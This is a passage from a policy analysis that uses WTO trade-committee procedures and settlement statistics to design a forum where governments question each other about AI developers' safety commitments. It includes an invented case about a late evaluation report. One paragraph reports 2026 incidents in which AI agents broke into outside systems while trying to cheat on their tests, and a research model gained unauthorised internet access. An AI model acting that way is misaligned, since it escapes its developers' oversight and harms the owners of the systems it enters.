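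Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, so a zero in this study does not establish a breach. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a developer may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. The researchers also excluded leaks and press reports, partly for fairness, so a company could score well by describing its own conduct favourably. A committee could still use the scores to decide what to ask. Cohere, for example, scored zero on weight security, and another government could ask Canada whether any official had checked how the company protects its models. But the study appeared in August 2025, two years after the first companies signed, so a committee that waited for such work would be asking about old conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report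 what they have done on each commitment, for instance six months after making it.

Anthropic rewrote a promise in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on. Anyone could object to the change without knowing anything about Anthropic's models. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. A delegate could usefully ask whether the new policy was compatible with the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Accusing Anthropic of breaking its pause commitments would be a mistake, because they no longer existed.

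WTO members routinely notify each other of changes like this. In the year to September 2025 they sent 1,789 follow-up notifications, which amend, correct or supplement earlier ones, according to the WTO. An AI forum could likewise expect each government to tell the others when a developer in its territory rewrote its safety framework. These notices could be voluntary at first. The WTO reported that in November 2026 the TBT Committee adopted guidelines for members that want to share information through notifications when they aren't required to.

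The best-known events of 2026 were incidents, including the summer break-ins by AI agents that prompted the Call for Control. Nguyen recounts that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests. OpenAI published an account of one such case, which involved the AI model host Hugging Face, and METR published an investigation in late August. On 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. The company itself described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

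In September OpenAI noticed a problem and stopped, which is roughly what governments want developers to do, so it isn't obvious that it broke any international promise. A committee could still ask what the US government knew at the time and whether it had told anyone else. Other governments would have had trouble asking even that if OpenAI had kept quiet. Outsiders could see the Google and Anthropic cases from what the companies published or failed to publish, but they couldn't see the model's internet access from outside the laboratory. A forum that relied on public sources would probably hear mostly about missing documents and altered policies, and would learn of dangerous events mainly from companies honest enough to report them. If it then treated those companies harshly, it would discourage further reports.

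### Who would have a reason to complain

Trade complaints usually have an identifiable victim. When Colombia restricted poultry from Chile in 2026, Chilean producers lost sales and could tell their ministry roughly how much. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons knowledge, everyone in the world faces a slightly higher risk, and most people will never know. Every government would benefit if another government complained, but the one that did would face the diplomatic consequences alone and receive only a small share of a benefit that nobody can measure.

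Some victims of AI incidents do resemble exporters. A company whose servers an escaped AI agent has entered knows about the incident, has costs to recover and can go to its government. But an international complaint is unlikely when the victim and the developer are from the same country, as in the Hugging Face case, where both Hugging Face and OpenAI are American. If the agent had entered a Dutch hospital's network, the Netherlands would have had a strong reason to raise a concern and its own evidence to support it. This motive arises only after the harm, so it does little to expose skipped tests.

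Competing developers might be a better substitute for exporters. A company that delays a model for two months of testing loses money if its rival does not, and its engineers can read the rival's safety report more critically than a diplomat can. Mistral AI might ask the French government to raise an American company's missing report for much the same reason that a tyre manufacturer complains about a foreign certificate. Companies might also use the forum to harass each other, or tacitly agree to leave each other alone because each has gaps in its own record. A government could guard against harassment by checking a company's claim before raising it, as trade ministries already have to do.

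Governments would also consider their relations with the answering state. Some close allies of the United States would hesitate to criticise an American developer in public because they rely on the United States for their defence. Trade experience suggests that alliances are a smaller obstacle than this implies. Between March 2018 and June 2025, the EU raised American import restrictions on apples and pears 22 times in the SPS Committee, and neither side treats this as a hostile act. Of the 39 new TBT concerns in the year to September 2025, 11 were about EU measures, more than for any other member. But trade committees discuss dozens of concerns at a sitting, so no single one attracts much attention. If an AI committee heard only three, a question from Britain to the United States would make the news. Allies would find it easier to ask if every member had to answer some routine questions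 at each meeting.

Governments may also be cautious about raising concerns because they depend on foreign models. Few countries have a frontier developer, and the others rely on models from abroad for a growing share of their business and public services. A government that hoped for early access to the next American model would not want to annoy the developer or the US government. But it would also suffer if the model proved unsafe, so it might prefer to ask privately. A confidential enquiry point would suit such a government better than a committee with public minutes, but other users of the model would learn nothing from the answer.

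Rivals such as the United States and China have an interest in drawing attention to each other's failures, and in trade they do so freely. The United States, for example, has complained in the TBT Committee about China's "secure and controllable" requirements for information technology. In AI, each would suspect that the other wanted to slow it down, and would probably dismiss the other's concern as a result. The state raising the concern might also have obtained its best evidence by spying, and so be unable to show it to the committee. A rival's complaint would be more credible if governments with no stake in the AI race joined it.

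Those governments may be the most likely to raise concerns regularly. Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, are home to none of the companies on the Dutch list, so they have less to fear from questions in return. They also have capable civil services. This is a guess based on their interests, since no government has yet had the opportunity to do so.

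### Who takes part in practice

Many governments never use the trade committees, even with a clear commercial motive. By the end of 2017, 73 WTO members, more than two-fifths of the membership, had never raised a TBT concern, and 61 of them had never had to answer one either. Except for Liechtenstein, they were poorer countries or countries in transition. Holzer thinks they may lack technical expertise or have too little trade at stake. By contrast, in November 2017 the EU raised 35 of the 57 concerns the TBT committee discussed, and the United States took the floor to raise concerns 28 times.

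More recent figures suggest wider participation, though they measure different things. According to the WTO, developing countries, alone or together with developed ones, raised 60% of the new concerns in the TBT Committee and 76% of those in the SPS Committee in 2025. These shares are weak evidence of how many countries took part, since a few large developing countries could account for much of them. Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025) reports that 21 members, or about one in eight, raised at least one SPS concern in 2024.

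The WTO has tried to get more governments to take part by training their officials. Twenty-six officials took an eight-week online course in 2025, studying committee documents and drafting their own statements. They then attended the November meeting of the SPS Committee, where several spoke. A separate scheme pairs less experienced officials with mentors. Training seems to have helped governments to send notifications. According to Business and Maritime West Africa, 17 African members submitted 46% of all TBT notifications in 2025. In the year to September 2025, Tanzania alone sent 232 new notifications, three times as many as the EU. It is probably easier to teach a ministry to report its own rules than to give it the laboratories, lawyers and exporters it needs to challenge other countries' rules.

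An AI forum would start with even fewer governments able to question others well. Reading a developer's safety report critically takes people who have tested such models, and few governments employ any. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but it was one of the 61 countries that had neither raised nor answered a TBT concern by 2017. Without help, it would probably take no active part in discussions of AI either. Britain, which has its own institute, might ask most of the questions, and the states being questioned could then portray the forum as a British project.

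A secretariat could do part of the work by going through the public record before each meeting and circulating a list of overdue safety frameworks, whistleblower channels that had not opened and company policies that had changed. The chair of the WTO's subsidies committee does something similar by announcing how many members have failed to report. No government would then have to risk goodwill by pointing out a missing document, and small delegations could work from the list. The list would not include a test that a company had quietly skipped, because nobody outside the company would know it had been skipped.

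## Raising and answering a concern, step by step

A government that suspects a lapse usually writes to the other government before it says anything in committee. In trade, it writes to the other government's enquiry point. *Reforming WTO Conflict Management* (Wolfe 2020) describes one such exchange. In December 2018 the EU gave notice that it planned not to renew its approval of the fungicide chlorothalonil. Six governments commented through the EU's enquiry point in February. At the committee's March meeting, three delegations submitted written questions and seven asked questions aloud, including four developing countries that had not written in February. The EU later answered in writing, and the issue came up at two more meetings.

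Most letters don't lead to a concern. Wolfe cites Karttunen's figures for 2005 to 2014, when other governments sent the EU 438 comments on its measures but raised only 65 concerns about measures of the EU or its member states. The EU didn't necessarily satisfy the rest, since several comments can be about one measure and some governments give up.

An AI forum would have to decide whether a government must write to the other government before raising a concern in committee. A letter can clear up a misunderstanding, for example when a ministry has published a test result on a website that nobody abroad knew about. But a government that wanted to stall could take months to reply. WTO members may go straight to the committee, as those four countries did over chlorothalonil. For AI, it would be reasonable to require a letter but let the raising state go to the committee after 30 days, with or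 without an answer.

### Getting a concern onto the agenda

Under the 2009 procedure, as Holzer describes it, the raising state had to tell the secretariat and the answering state about its concern at least two weeks before the meeting, and the secretariat had to send out the draft agenda at least ten days before. The committee has since lengthened these periods to 20 and 15 calendar days, according to the WTO's *eAgenda*, a presentation on the online system members use to submit concerns. The dates below, for a meeting that began on 16 November 2022, come from the WTO's *16-18 November 2022 TBT Committee Meeting Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022).

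| Step | Date | Days before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Members can start submitting and supporting concerns | 27 September | 50 |
| Last day to submit a concern for the agenda | 27 October | 20 |
| Secretariat circulates the agenda | 1 November | 15 |
| Raising states upload their statements | 11 November | 5 |
| Answering states upload their replies | 15 November | 1 |
| Last day to upload statements for the minutes | 21 November | After the meeting |
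| Secretariat circulates the minutes | End of January | After the meeting |

The committee encourages members to upload statements and replies before the meeting but doesn't require it, so an answering state can withhold its reply until it speaks. The 2009 rules also let a member raise a concern after the deadline if it had warned the answering state, and the committee took up such concerns at the end of the meeting. The Goods Council has a single deadline of 15 calendar days for agenda items, which it agreed on in April 2023.

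The answering state can see from the agenda which governments will support a concern and how often members have raised it before. The agenda for November 2022 listed twelve governments that would support Kenya's new concern about EU limits on two insecticides. EU officials therefore had two weeks to prepare for a complaint from thirteen governments, and could call any of them beforehand. The same agenda recorded that members had already raised China's rules on information security products 35 times.

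An AI forum could copy the 20-day notice period. The answering state's diplomats would need most of that time to get the facts from a company and perhaps clear the reply with a security agency. A shorter period would suit AI better, since a developer can release a model and amend its safety report within three weeks, but more states would probably reply only that they were looking into the matter. Keeping the slot for late concerns seems better than shortening the notice period for every concern.

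The agenda could also label each concern by type. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues, in a later version of their study, divided 555 TBT concerns into those that sought information and those that challenged whether a member was complying with the agreement. A government might find it easier to question an ally if the item were labelled "request for information". The label would soon lose its value, though, if every government used it to soften accusations.

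### Why the private talks matter

Once the agenda is out, the two governments often meet privately, usually on the eve of the committee meeting. If they settle the matter, the raising state asks the secretariat to take the concern off the list. Wolfe observes that putting an issue on the agenda can itself prompt talks that resolve it before the meeting. This is partly because listing a concern sets a deadline. A letter about the concern may sit with a junior official until it is listed, but then the responding government's delegation in Geneva needs a statement to read out, and someone in the capital with authority over the subject has to approve it. An official there who already thought the rule was a mistake can also use the coming meeting to argue the case to colleagues.

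The records contain little detail about these withdrawals. At the start of the discussion in June 2016, the chair announced that members had withdrawn four concerns, including one about Chilean rules on antimicrobial products and one about Saudi requirements for tyres. The WTO's *Minutes of the Meeting of 15-16 June 2016* (2016) list the titles of the concerns but not the reasons for withdrawing them. In July 2023 the SPS Committee discussed 46 concerns, and members withdrew three more after progress in private talks, according to the WTO's *Members make headway on enhancing SPS Agreement implementation ahead of MC13* (2023). Three out of 49 is a small share, but it leaves out the unknown number of cases in which a government gave way as soon as it heard that a concern was coming.

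When two sides settle a concern privately, the other members may not learn what they agreed. Wolfe says that members are reluctant to report such solutions, especially discriminatory ones, and that a large trading power that has found its own way around a barrier may prefer not to tell the rest. This would matter more in AI. Suppose one state asked another about a missing safety evaluation and privately received a copy. The first state would be satisfied and withdraw its concern, but every other country whose hospitals and banks used the model would learn nothing.

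A forum could let states withdraw concerns without explanation, which makes it easier for the answering state to give way because it doesn't have to admit anything. Or it could require the two sides to agree on one public sentence describing what has changed. The sentence seems worth the small loss of confidentiality, and where the commitment was to publish something, the fix will be public anyway.

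An AI forum would also have to decide when to make the list public. The WTO marked its November 2022 agenda "restricted", but for the March 2024 meeting it published a list that named the raising and supporting members. If an AI forum published its list at once, the answering state would face journalists before it had spoken to the raising state, and might harden its position. If the forum published nothing until after the meeting, the deadline would lose much of its force. The forum could send the list to governments 20 days before a meeting and publish it five days before, leaving out any concerns withdrawn by then. This would give the answering state about two weeks to resolve the concern without publicity.

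### The statement and the reply

In the meeting, the chair calls first on the states that raised a concern and then on those supporting it. In June 2016, for example, Turkey raised a concern about an Egyptian decree that required foreign manufacturers to register before they could export certain goods to Egypt. The decree had taken effect on 16 March, before Egypt's 1 April deadline for comments. Turkey asked how Egypt would decide that a document was invalid, what inspections it would carry out, and what would happen to a company it rejected. It also requested a list of the companies registered so far and the average time registration took. Switzerland, the EU, South Africa and Australia spoke in support, as did the United States, which asked Egypt to suspend the decree.

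Turkey's requests for a list and an average are good models for a safety concern, because everyone present can tell whether Egypt has supplied them. A general request that Egypt respect its obligations would have been much easier to answer but much less useful.

At the same meeting, Ukraine accused Russia of banning Ukrainian beer, confectionery, wallpaper and other goods without justification and of refusing to hand over its test results. The Russian delegate replied that Russia had only suspended the imports temporarily, that Ukraine had in most cases failed to provide the required documents, and that a Russian law prevented officials from giving test results to private parties. He said he hoped for a solution that satisfied both sides. The committee could not check any of these claims. A government with a reluctant AI developer could give almost the same reply, saying that the matter is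 under review, that the company has not sent the documents, and that the law protects the company's secrets.

Both trade agreements require a government to explain the reasons for certain rules if another member asks, but neither sets a deadline for doing so. In May 2026 the United States told the Goods Council that many written questions in WTO committees had gone unanswered for years, and that its complaint was about missing replies, not poor ones. Another member pointed out that the United States and the EU had also failed to answer some questions, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026).

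A duty to answer by a fixed date would help an AI forum more than it would help the WTO, because many frontier AI commitments are vague. A rule such as "reply in writing within 30 days" makes clear who must act, what they must do and by when, and others can see whether they did it. A state that stayed silent would be breaking that rule, even if its original commitment was too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Some governments might refuse to join a forum with such a duty, and others would send replies with no substance. Even an empty reply is better than none, because a journalist or a parliament can quote it to the minister. To make the duty easier to accept, the forum could state that answering a concern does not amount to admitting an obligation to the state that raised it.

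Governments can answer concerns in writing without waiting for a meeting. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the TBT Committee dealt with 72 concerns entirely in writing, and members exchanged more than 270 statements, according to the WTO's *Record number of concerns about technical barriers to trade raised*. Wolfe lists written questions and answers and remote participation among useful reforms, partly because many developing countries have few officials in Geneva and little time to prepare. However, lawyers can remove anything informative from a written answer, and delegates who never meet can't resolve concerns informally. Trade delegates already mostly read out prepared texts, though, so a forum would lose little by exchanging those texts beforehand and keeping the meeting for follow-up questions.

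### Who is in the room, and what they may say there

Some international organisations attend the TBT Committee as observers and report on their own work, but only members can log in to the system that holds the statements. Outside speakers appear at separate themed sessions, which the WTO records and puts online. The sessions at the hundredth meeting covered subjects such as 3D printing.

Whether an AI committee should meet in public depends on how it would put pressure on its members. Trade delegates can discuss concerns in private because a legal case remains possible. An AI committee would have no court, at least at first, so it would rely more on publicity. But officials are unlikely to admit in public that their institute never finished a test, and a careless remark about a listed company could move its share price. Meeting in private but publishing the list of concerns and the written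 answers would probably keep most of the pressure while leaving officials some room to be frank.

A delegate who hears that a test result is too dangerous to publish usually cannot judge whether this is true, but someone who runs such tests can. Yet if companies sat in the main meeting, the largest developers would send more people than most governments would. The forum could hold a technical session with developers and independent evaluators the day before, then let governments raise and answer the concerns themselves in the main meeting. The experts at the technical session would need to say who pays them.

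Some concerns can reveal dangerous information. If a state writes that a developer has not fixed a particular way of extracting instructions for making a pathogen, every reader learns that the method still works. The forum could require a concern to name only the promise, the date and the action that was not taken, with the technical detail in an annex that only named officials receive. States raising concerns would have to accept this even when the detail was their best evidence.

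A concern is harder to resolve when the answering state withholds information and says that releasing it would be dangerous. The Paris signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, but the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. If each government decides for itself, it can call an embarrassing result sensitive, just as it would instructions for making a weapon. The forum could ask the state to list the headings it withheld and give a reason for each. It could also ask the state to let someone both sides trust read the material and report only whether the reasons were sound. States would accept the request for a list more readily than the request for a reader, and they would probably refuse a reader altogether for tests that draw on classified information.

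### The minutes and the next meeting

Delegates at the November 2022 meeting had three days after it ended to upload their final texts. Their spoken statements were the definitive record unless they asked the secretariat to use the written version. The minutes were due at the end of January, more than two months after the meeting. The minutes of the June 2016 meeting ran to 72 pages and came out on 22 September, over three months after it ended. Such delays do little harm when the subject is a labelling rule that will be in force for years. An AI forum would do better to publish the written answers within a week and the full minutes later.

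A raising state that is dissatisfied with the reply has to put the concern on each new agenda itself and risks a reputation for nagging. A forum could instead bring concerns back automatically, which would help small states that are wary of annoying a powerful one but would also fill the agenda. The SPS Committee's list is already long. It grew from 71 concerns in November 2025 to 79 in June 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026), and nearly all of the 78 heard in November 2026 were old ones. An AI forum could limit automatic return to concerns that have had no written answer and let the raising state decide about the others. It would also need a rule on who reports that a concern is settled.

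### Concerns that cannot wait

The TBT Committee's next meeting after November 2022 was due to begin on 8 March 2023. A government that found a problem on 28 October, the day after the list closed, would have waited 131 days for an ordinary hearing. It could have tried the slot for late concerns, but only if its officials were ready within three weeks. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days, so a committee on this calendar could not have put it on an agenda before the pause ended.

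The SPS Committee's practice differs mainly in having a procedure for use between meetings. Under the WTO's *Procedure to Encourage and Facilitate the Resolution of Specific Sanitary or Phytosanitary Issues* (2014), a member can ask another for talks at any time, in writing, copying the chair and the secretariat. The other member has 30 days to accept or refuse, and if it refuses it should address the substance as far as possible. If it accepts, the two choose a facilitator together, normally the committee's chair, who can suggest ways forward if both sides agree. They also decide whether to bring in technical experts or other governments. The talks are confidential and should take no more than 180 days. At the next meeting, the chair tells the committee which requests members have made and whether the other side accepted.

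Most of this would suit an AI forum. The announcement puts some pressure on a state that refuses to talk, and the confidentiality lets two governments discuss details that neither would put in a public statement. But the procedure is voluntary, and its time limits are too long for AI. A developer might have replaced the model in question by the end of 180 days. Limits of ten days to accept or refuse and 60 days for the talks would be more useful, though a small ministry would struggle to meet them.

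Three meetings a year, with written questions allowed at any time, would be cheaper than monthly sessions and almost as quick. Monthly sessions would keep up with model releases, but small delegations would soon stop attending, and ministries would have little time to change anything between sessions.

Neither arrangement suits an emergency. If an AI agent is loose in another country's computer systems, the government there needs a telephone number and technical help within hours, and the developer's home government should be able to speak without worrying that its words will be quoted against it later. The Paris Declaration treats rapid alerts as a separate task, and it would be sensible to keep them apart from the questioning. The committee could ask afterwards whether the warning came in time.

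### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the states Corvania and Estmere and the AI model Heron 3. Both states have signed the Paris Declaration and belong to a forum that follows the TBT calendar and requires members to answer in writing within 30 days of a meeting. The clause on publishing evaluation findings currently has no deadline, and it is unclear who must publish. The case assumes that the signatories fix this in January 2027 by agreeing that each government will publish the non-sensitive findings of its own AI institute within 60 days of completing an evaluation.

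Estmere's institute finishes testing Heron 3 on 1 February 2027. Corvania's officials learn of the test from the developer's own safety report. When the 60 days end on 2 April, the shared repository contains nothing. On 12 April Corvania writes to Estmere's enquiry point, which replies on 10 May that the matter is receiving attention. Corvania submits a concern on 26 May, one day before the list closes for the meeting of 16 June. The secretariat circulates the agenda on 1 June, and two other governments add their names in support.

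On 14 June officials from the two states meet privately. Estmere's delegate explains that the institute has a summary ready but that the interior ministry has not cleared it, and asks Corvania to withdraw the concern. Corvania offers to do so if Estmere names a date. The delegate has no authority to name one, so the concern goes ahead. Corvania's statement reads:

> Estmere's AI institute completed its evaluation of Heron 3 on 1 February, according to the developer's safety report. Estmere agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of such evaluations within 60 days, and that period ended on 2 April. Corvania has not found the findings in the shared repository. Will Estmere publish them, and on what date? Is it withholding any part as sensitive and, if so, under which headings and for what reason?

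The reply is courteous and short:

> Estmere thanks Corvania for its interest and remains fully committed to the Paris Declaration. Parts of the evaluation concern cyber capabilities that could help an attacker, and a security review is still under way. Estmere will inform the committee when the review is complete.

Corvania's delegate then asks whether Estmere could publish the parts unrelated to cyber capabilities now, since the review does not affect them. The delegate also asks for the date in writing. Under the forum's rules, Estmere has until 16 July to answer.

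In the first ending, Estmere corrects the lapse. On 9 July it posts an eight-page summary, with the cyber section removed and a sentence explaining why. At the next meeting, on 13 October, Corvania thanks Estmere and reports that it is satisfied. The findings are more than three months late, but users of Heron 3 can now read them. The committee's contribution is hard to judge, because the interior ministry might have cleared the summary in July anyway. Corvania could learn something by privately asking the institute's staff when the ministry started returning their calls.

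In the second, Estmere explains the lapse away. It says in its letter of 15 July that the work on Heron 3 was a pilot exercise to try out new methods and therefore not an evaluation under the declaration. This might be true. Corvania can point out in October that the developer called the work an evaluation, but it has not seen the institute's papers and cannot prove its case. It can still ask the committee to agree that any test whose results a government or developer cites in public counts as an evaluation. If the members accept, Estmere will have kept its findings on Heron 3 to itself but will find the same excuse harder to use for the next model. Estmere may object to the new wording, and because the committee decides by consensus, its objection would be enough to block the change.

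In the third, 16 July passes without a letter. The secretariat puts the concern back on the agenda for 13 October and marks it as unanswered. Estmere's delegate reads out the June statement again, almost word for word. Five governments now support Corvania, and a newspaper in Estmere prints a short article. By the following meeting, on 16 February 2028, the developer has withdrawn Heron 3 and released a successor. The institute has tested the successor too, and has again published nothing. Corvania could raise a second concern about the new model, but if there is no backstop, Estmere can treat that one the same way.

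## How many concerns are settled, and how to read the figures

If Estmere publishes its findings and Corvania tells the committee that it is satisfied, the concern is recorded as resolved. WTO committees keep similar records, and the SPS Committee's is the most encouraging. From 1995 to November 2026, that committee heard 640 concerns, excluding five new ones raised at that month's meeting. Members had reported 326 (51%) as resolved and 75 (12%) as partially resolved, which the WTO combines into a rate of 63%.

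A partial resolution can mean that only some of the governments involved have settled. *Sanitary and Phyto-Sanitary Measures* (Grant and Arita 2017), a study by two agricultural economists, describes a complaint that the United States and the EU made in 2004 about many countries' import restrictions over mad cow disease. It became partially resolved in 2013, when the complainants had settled with some of those countries. The 63% alone doesn't show how much was left unresolved in the other 75 cases.

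### Settlements that appear when somebody asks

Members don't always tell the committee when a problem goes away, so the secretariat asks them. In 2026 it contacted 39 members about their concerns that had not come up since November 2024. Twenty-five replied, and the secretariat counted 55 concerns as resolved and 19 as partially resolved from their answers.

Those 74 concerns can account for a good deal of the rate. If none of them had a reported outcome before the secretariat asked, the rate rose from 51% (327 of 640) to 63% once it did. The increase would be smaller if some of the 55 had already been counted as partially resolved. Either way, the rate could rise without any government changing a rule in 2026, since some had presumably changed their rules earlier without anyone reporting it.

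Fourteen members did not reply, and some of their concerns have probably ended too. Of the 640 concerns, 239 had no reported settlement. Members raised only 73 old concerns in November 2026, so at least 166, about a quarter of the total, were off the agenda with no reported outcome. The settlement rate would be 89% if every concern absent from the agenda counted as settled, but 51% if only full resolutions counted.

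Grant and Arita found that one of the cases whose official outcome is "not reported" was probably settled. In April 2003 the EU complained that Mexico was still restricting Austrian animal products because of foot-and-mouth disease, although Austria had not had an outbreak since 1991. By June the two sides had held talks, and Mexico expected to resolve the issue soon.

The rise in the SPS settlement rate from 45% at the end of 2015 to 63% in November 2026 is weak evidence that the committee has become much better at settling concerns, because the old concerns have had another ten years to end and the secretariat has had another ten years to ask about them. The 45% is Grant and Arita's figure for the 398 concerns that members had raised by the end of 2015, counting partial resolutions. Holzer, citing the WTO's annual report for 2016, put the rate at about 40%. Going by Grant and Arita's count,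 members reported roughly 222 further settlements between 2015 and November 2026 and raised 242 new concerns. Settlements therefore almost kept pace with new concerns, which is a respectable result but less striking than the rise in the rate.

### Why the Goods Council's rate fell

The Goods Council started counting settled concerns much later, after a decision in July 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members address trade concerns, current trade tensions at Goods Council meeting* (2025). The secretariat's first report, that November, found that nearly half of the concerns since 1995 had been fully or partially resolved, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025). In May 2026 the figure was 108 concerns, or about half of the "relevant" ones, according to Freight News. Six months later it was 85 out of 241, or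 35%.

The number of settled concerns fell by 23, or about one in five, in six months. Settled concerns seldom reopen, so the drop probably comes from the new counting method. The WTO says the council decided to follow its subsidiary committees and count concerns as settled based only on reports from the members that raised them. The earlier count must have accepted some other source, most likely the states answering the concerns.

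This doesn't prove that answering states had exaggerated, because the remaining 156 concerns include some that the raising member called unresolved and others on which it had provided no information. A government that was satisfied but never returned the form affects the rate in the same way as one that was still dissatisfied. Still, an answering state has an obvious reason to declare a matter closed, and a raising state has an obvious reason to disagree if its exporters are still losing sales.

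The denominator may have changed as well. If the 108 concerns in May were exactly half of the relevant ones, the total was 216, compared with 241 in November. Dividing 108 by 241 gives 45%, so on this reading the larger denominator accounts for about five points of the fall and the stricter source for about ten. If "about half" loosely meant 45%, the denominator didn't change and the stricter source accounts for the whole fall. Only 46 of the 85 were fully resolved, which is 19% of all concerns. A critic of the council could therefore truthfully quote a rate less than half the one its supporters quoted in May.

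The 63% and the 35% don't show that the SPS Committee works nearly twice as well as the Goods Council, because SPS members began reporting outcomes years earlier and the council hears harder cases. The new concerns raised there in May 2026 included American tariffs and investigations, British restrictions on steel and a proposed EU law on cybersecurity. A committee discussion is less likely to persuade a government to give up a tariff policy than to simplify a certificate for mangoes.

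In March 2026 another goods committee tried to make reporting routine. The Committee on Market Access, which deals with tariffs and similar barriers, added a permanent agenda item for members to report concerns that have ended. The secretariat will mark these as resolved or partially resolved in a public database, according to Freight News' *WTO's Market Access Committee adopts a resolution to record the resolution* (2026). Asking at every meeting should capture more settlements while the officials involved still remember them, but reporting is voluntary, so delegates with nothing good to report can stay silent.

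### Guessing from silence in the TBT Committee

When Holzer studied the TBT Committee in 2018, its members did not report outcomes, so researchers had to infer them from the agenda. The usual estimate comes from Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström, whose study *In the Shadow of the DSU* (2013) is named after the WTO's rules for formal disputes. According to Holzer, they treated a concern as serious if members had raised it at three or more meetings. If nobody then raised it at six consecutive meetings, or two years, they assumed that members had dropped it for good. By this measure, members had resolved roughly half of the serious concerns.

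Concerns assumed to be settled usually stay off the agenda, but Holzer found several exceptions. A concern about China's testing of medical devices came back after six years. Members raised one about India's rules on food adulteration three times in 2009 and again in 2012. They also revived concerns about European ecodesign requirements and Peruvian footwear labels. A count made during the quiet years would have included some of these as successes.

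A more common problem is that nobody knows why a concern stopped. The answering state may have changed its rule, exporters may have adapted to the existing rule, the two governments may have reached a deal elsewhere, or the raising state may have given up. Members discussed Brazil's ban on flavoured cigarettes at five meetings in 2011 and 2012, then stopped because Brazil's Supreme Court had suspended the ban. The court upheld it in February 2018. For more than five years, the concern would have looked settled even though the committee had not resolved it.

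The method can also understate the committee's success. It leaves out concerns that members raised only once or twice, which would include any that got a quick, complete answer. A recent concern can't count as settled until two years have passed, even if the answering state has already withdrawn the rule.

Silence would be even harder to interpret for concerns about AI. If Corvania lost patience in the third ending of the Heron 3 case and stopped asking in February 2028, Horn and colleagues' rule would count the concern as dropped by 2030, alongside those that ended well. Exporters also have a reason to keep complaining while a product rule is in force, but the reason to complain about an AI model disappears once the model is no longer in use.

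TBT members now announce some outcomes. According to Business and Maritime West Africa, the United States reported in March 2026 that it had resolved a concern with Malaysia about alcoholic drinks. It also welcomed Spain's withdrawal of a draft decree on consumer labelling and India's cancellation of quality control orders for certain chemicals. In November the committee heard good news about three earlier concerns, the WTO reported. For example, Britain, Australia and Canada described progress on Indonesia's halal law, and Mexico described progress with South Africa.

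These announcements are better evidence than silence because a government is saying that a specific rule has changed, which others can check. But they are few compared with the 79 concerns on the November agenda, and "progress" on the halal law doesn't show whether exporters can sell more than before. Announcements alone can't be used to calculate the share of concerns that are settled, because members volunteer successes and nobody has to report on the rest.

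### How long concerns last and what they cost

The resolution rate varies with the kind of problem. Grant and Arita found that members had fully or partially resolved 53% of plant health concerns and 49% of animal health concerns, but only 35% of food safety concerns. A likely reason is that the case for an import ban ends when the outbreak does. A limit on pesticide residues, by contrast, usually reflects a lasting decision about how much risk is acceptable, which governments don't expect to revise every time an exporter objects.

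The settlement rate also varies with whose rule is in question. It was 51% when the EU raised or supported a concern and 31% when the concern was about an EU measure. For the United States, the rates were 47% and 35%. This suggests that large markets are more likely to get concessions than to make them. However, about half of the concerns about EU measures involved food safety, where rates are low anyway, so the subject may explain some of the EU's gap. If American companies remain the leading AI developers, the United States would have to answer many of the most important concerns in an AI forum, and the lower rates of 31% and 35% would be more relevant.

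Concerns that ended had lasted three to four years on average. Those about American measures averaged 2.4 years and those about EU measures 5.3, and a few in each category of SPS concern took more than a decade. These averages leave out concerns that are still open, many of which are old, so the typical wait is probably longer. However, some recorded waits may be too long, because a government that reports a settlement only when the secretariat asks may be reporting one from two years earlier. Even a wait of 2.4 years would be too long for most lapses in AI safety.

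Grant and Arita estimated the effect on trade by matching 381 concerns from 1995 to 2014 with records of farm and food trade among 100 countries. For each product and pair of countries, they compared years with an active concern to years without one. Trade was on average 41% lower while a concern was active. It was 54% lower for concerns about animal health and 34% lower for concerns about plant health.

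These figures measure how badly trade was doing while governments were complaining, not the value of raising a concern. The restriction itself is the most likely cause of the poor trade. The comparison years include those before the restriction as well as those after the settlement, so the 41% doesn't measure recovery. Trade can also fall for other reasons. For example, a country with foot-and-mouth disease may have less beef to sell, whatever its customers decide. Grant and Arita did not control for such factors and say that their method can't establish cause.

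The study does provide some evidence that committees settle more than trivial matters. While a concern was active, trade was on average 73% lower for members that later reported it resolved, 59% lower for those that reported it partially resolved, and 30% lower where it was unresolved or had no reported outcome. If governments had settled only the matters that cost exporters little, the order would probably be the reverse. Grant and Arita suggest that members try harder to resolve concerns that hurt their trade more. The evidence is limited because the averages use percentages and ignore the size of the trade. A 73% fall in a small trade in cut flowers raises the average more than a 30% fall in a large trade in beef.

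It is uncertain how far this applies to product rules in general. Cororaton and Orden (2019), in *The Importance of Technical Barriers to Agri-Food Trade*, counted 212 TBT concerns about farm and food products and 336 about everything else from 1995 to 2017. Most of these concerns were therefore about goods that Grant and Arita did not study, such as tyres and electronics.

Cernat and Boucher (2021), in *Multilateral cooperation behind the trade war headlines*, make a more ambitious estimate, calculating that the TBT Committee's work removed €80 billion of unnecessary trade costs on EU exports over a decade. The European Commission's accompanying announcement (2021), which has the same title, presents the study as the Commission's own. The Commission also represents the EU in the committee, so it was valuing work in which it had taken a large part. The sum may well be large, but crediting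 all €80 billion to the committee would require showing that other governments would have kept every one of those costs in place if nobody had raised them in Geneva.

The European Commission's *Report Brochure on the 2023 implementation and enforcement report* (2023) gives a figure that addresses this point more directly. The Commission estimates that its efforts to remove trade barriers between 2017 and 2021 made EU exports €7.2 billion higher than they would otherwise have been. The estimate covers barriers removed by every route, and the committees account for only part of it. It also can't be compared directly with the €80 billion, because it measures extra exports rather than lower costs. A company that saves a million euros on certificates keeps the full amount, while one that sells an extra million euros' worth of cheese has to cover the cost of making it.

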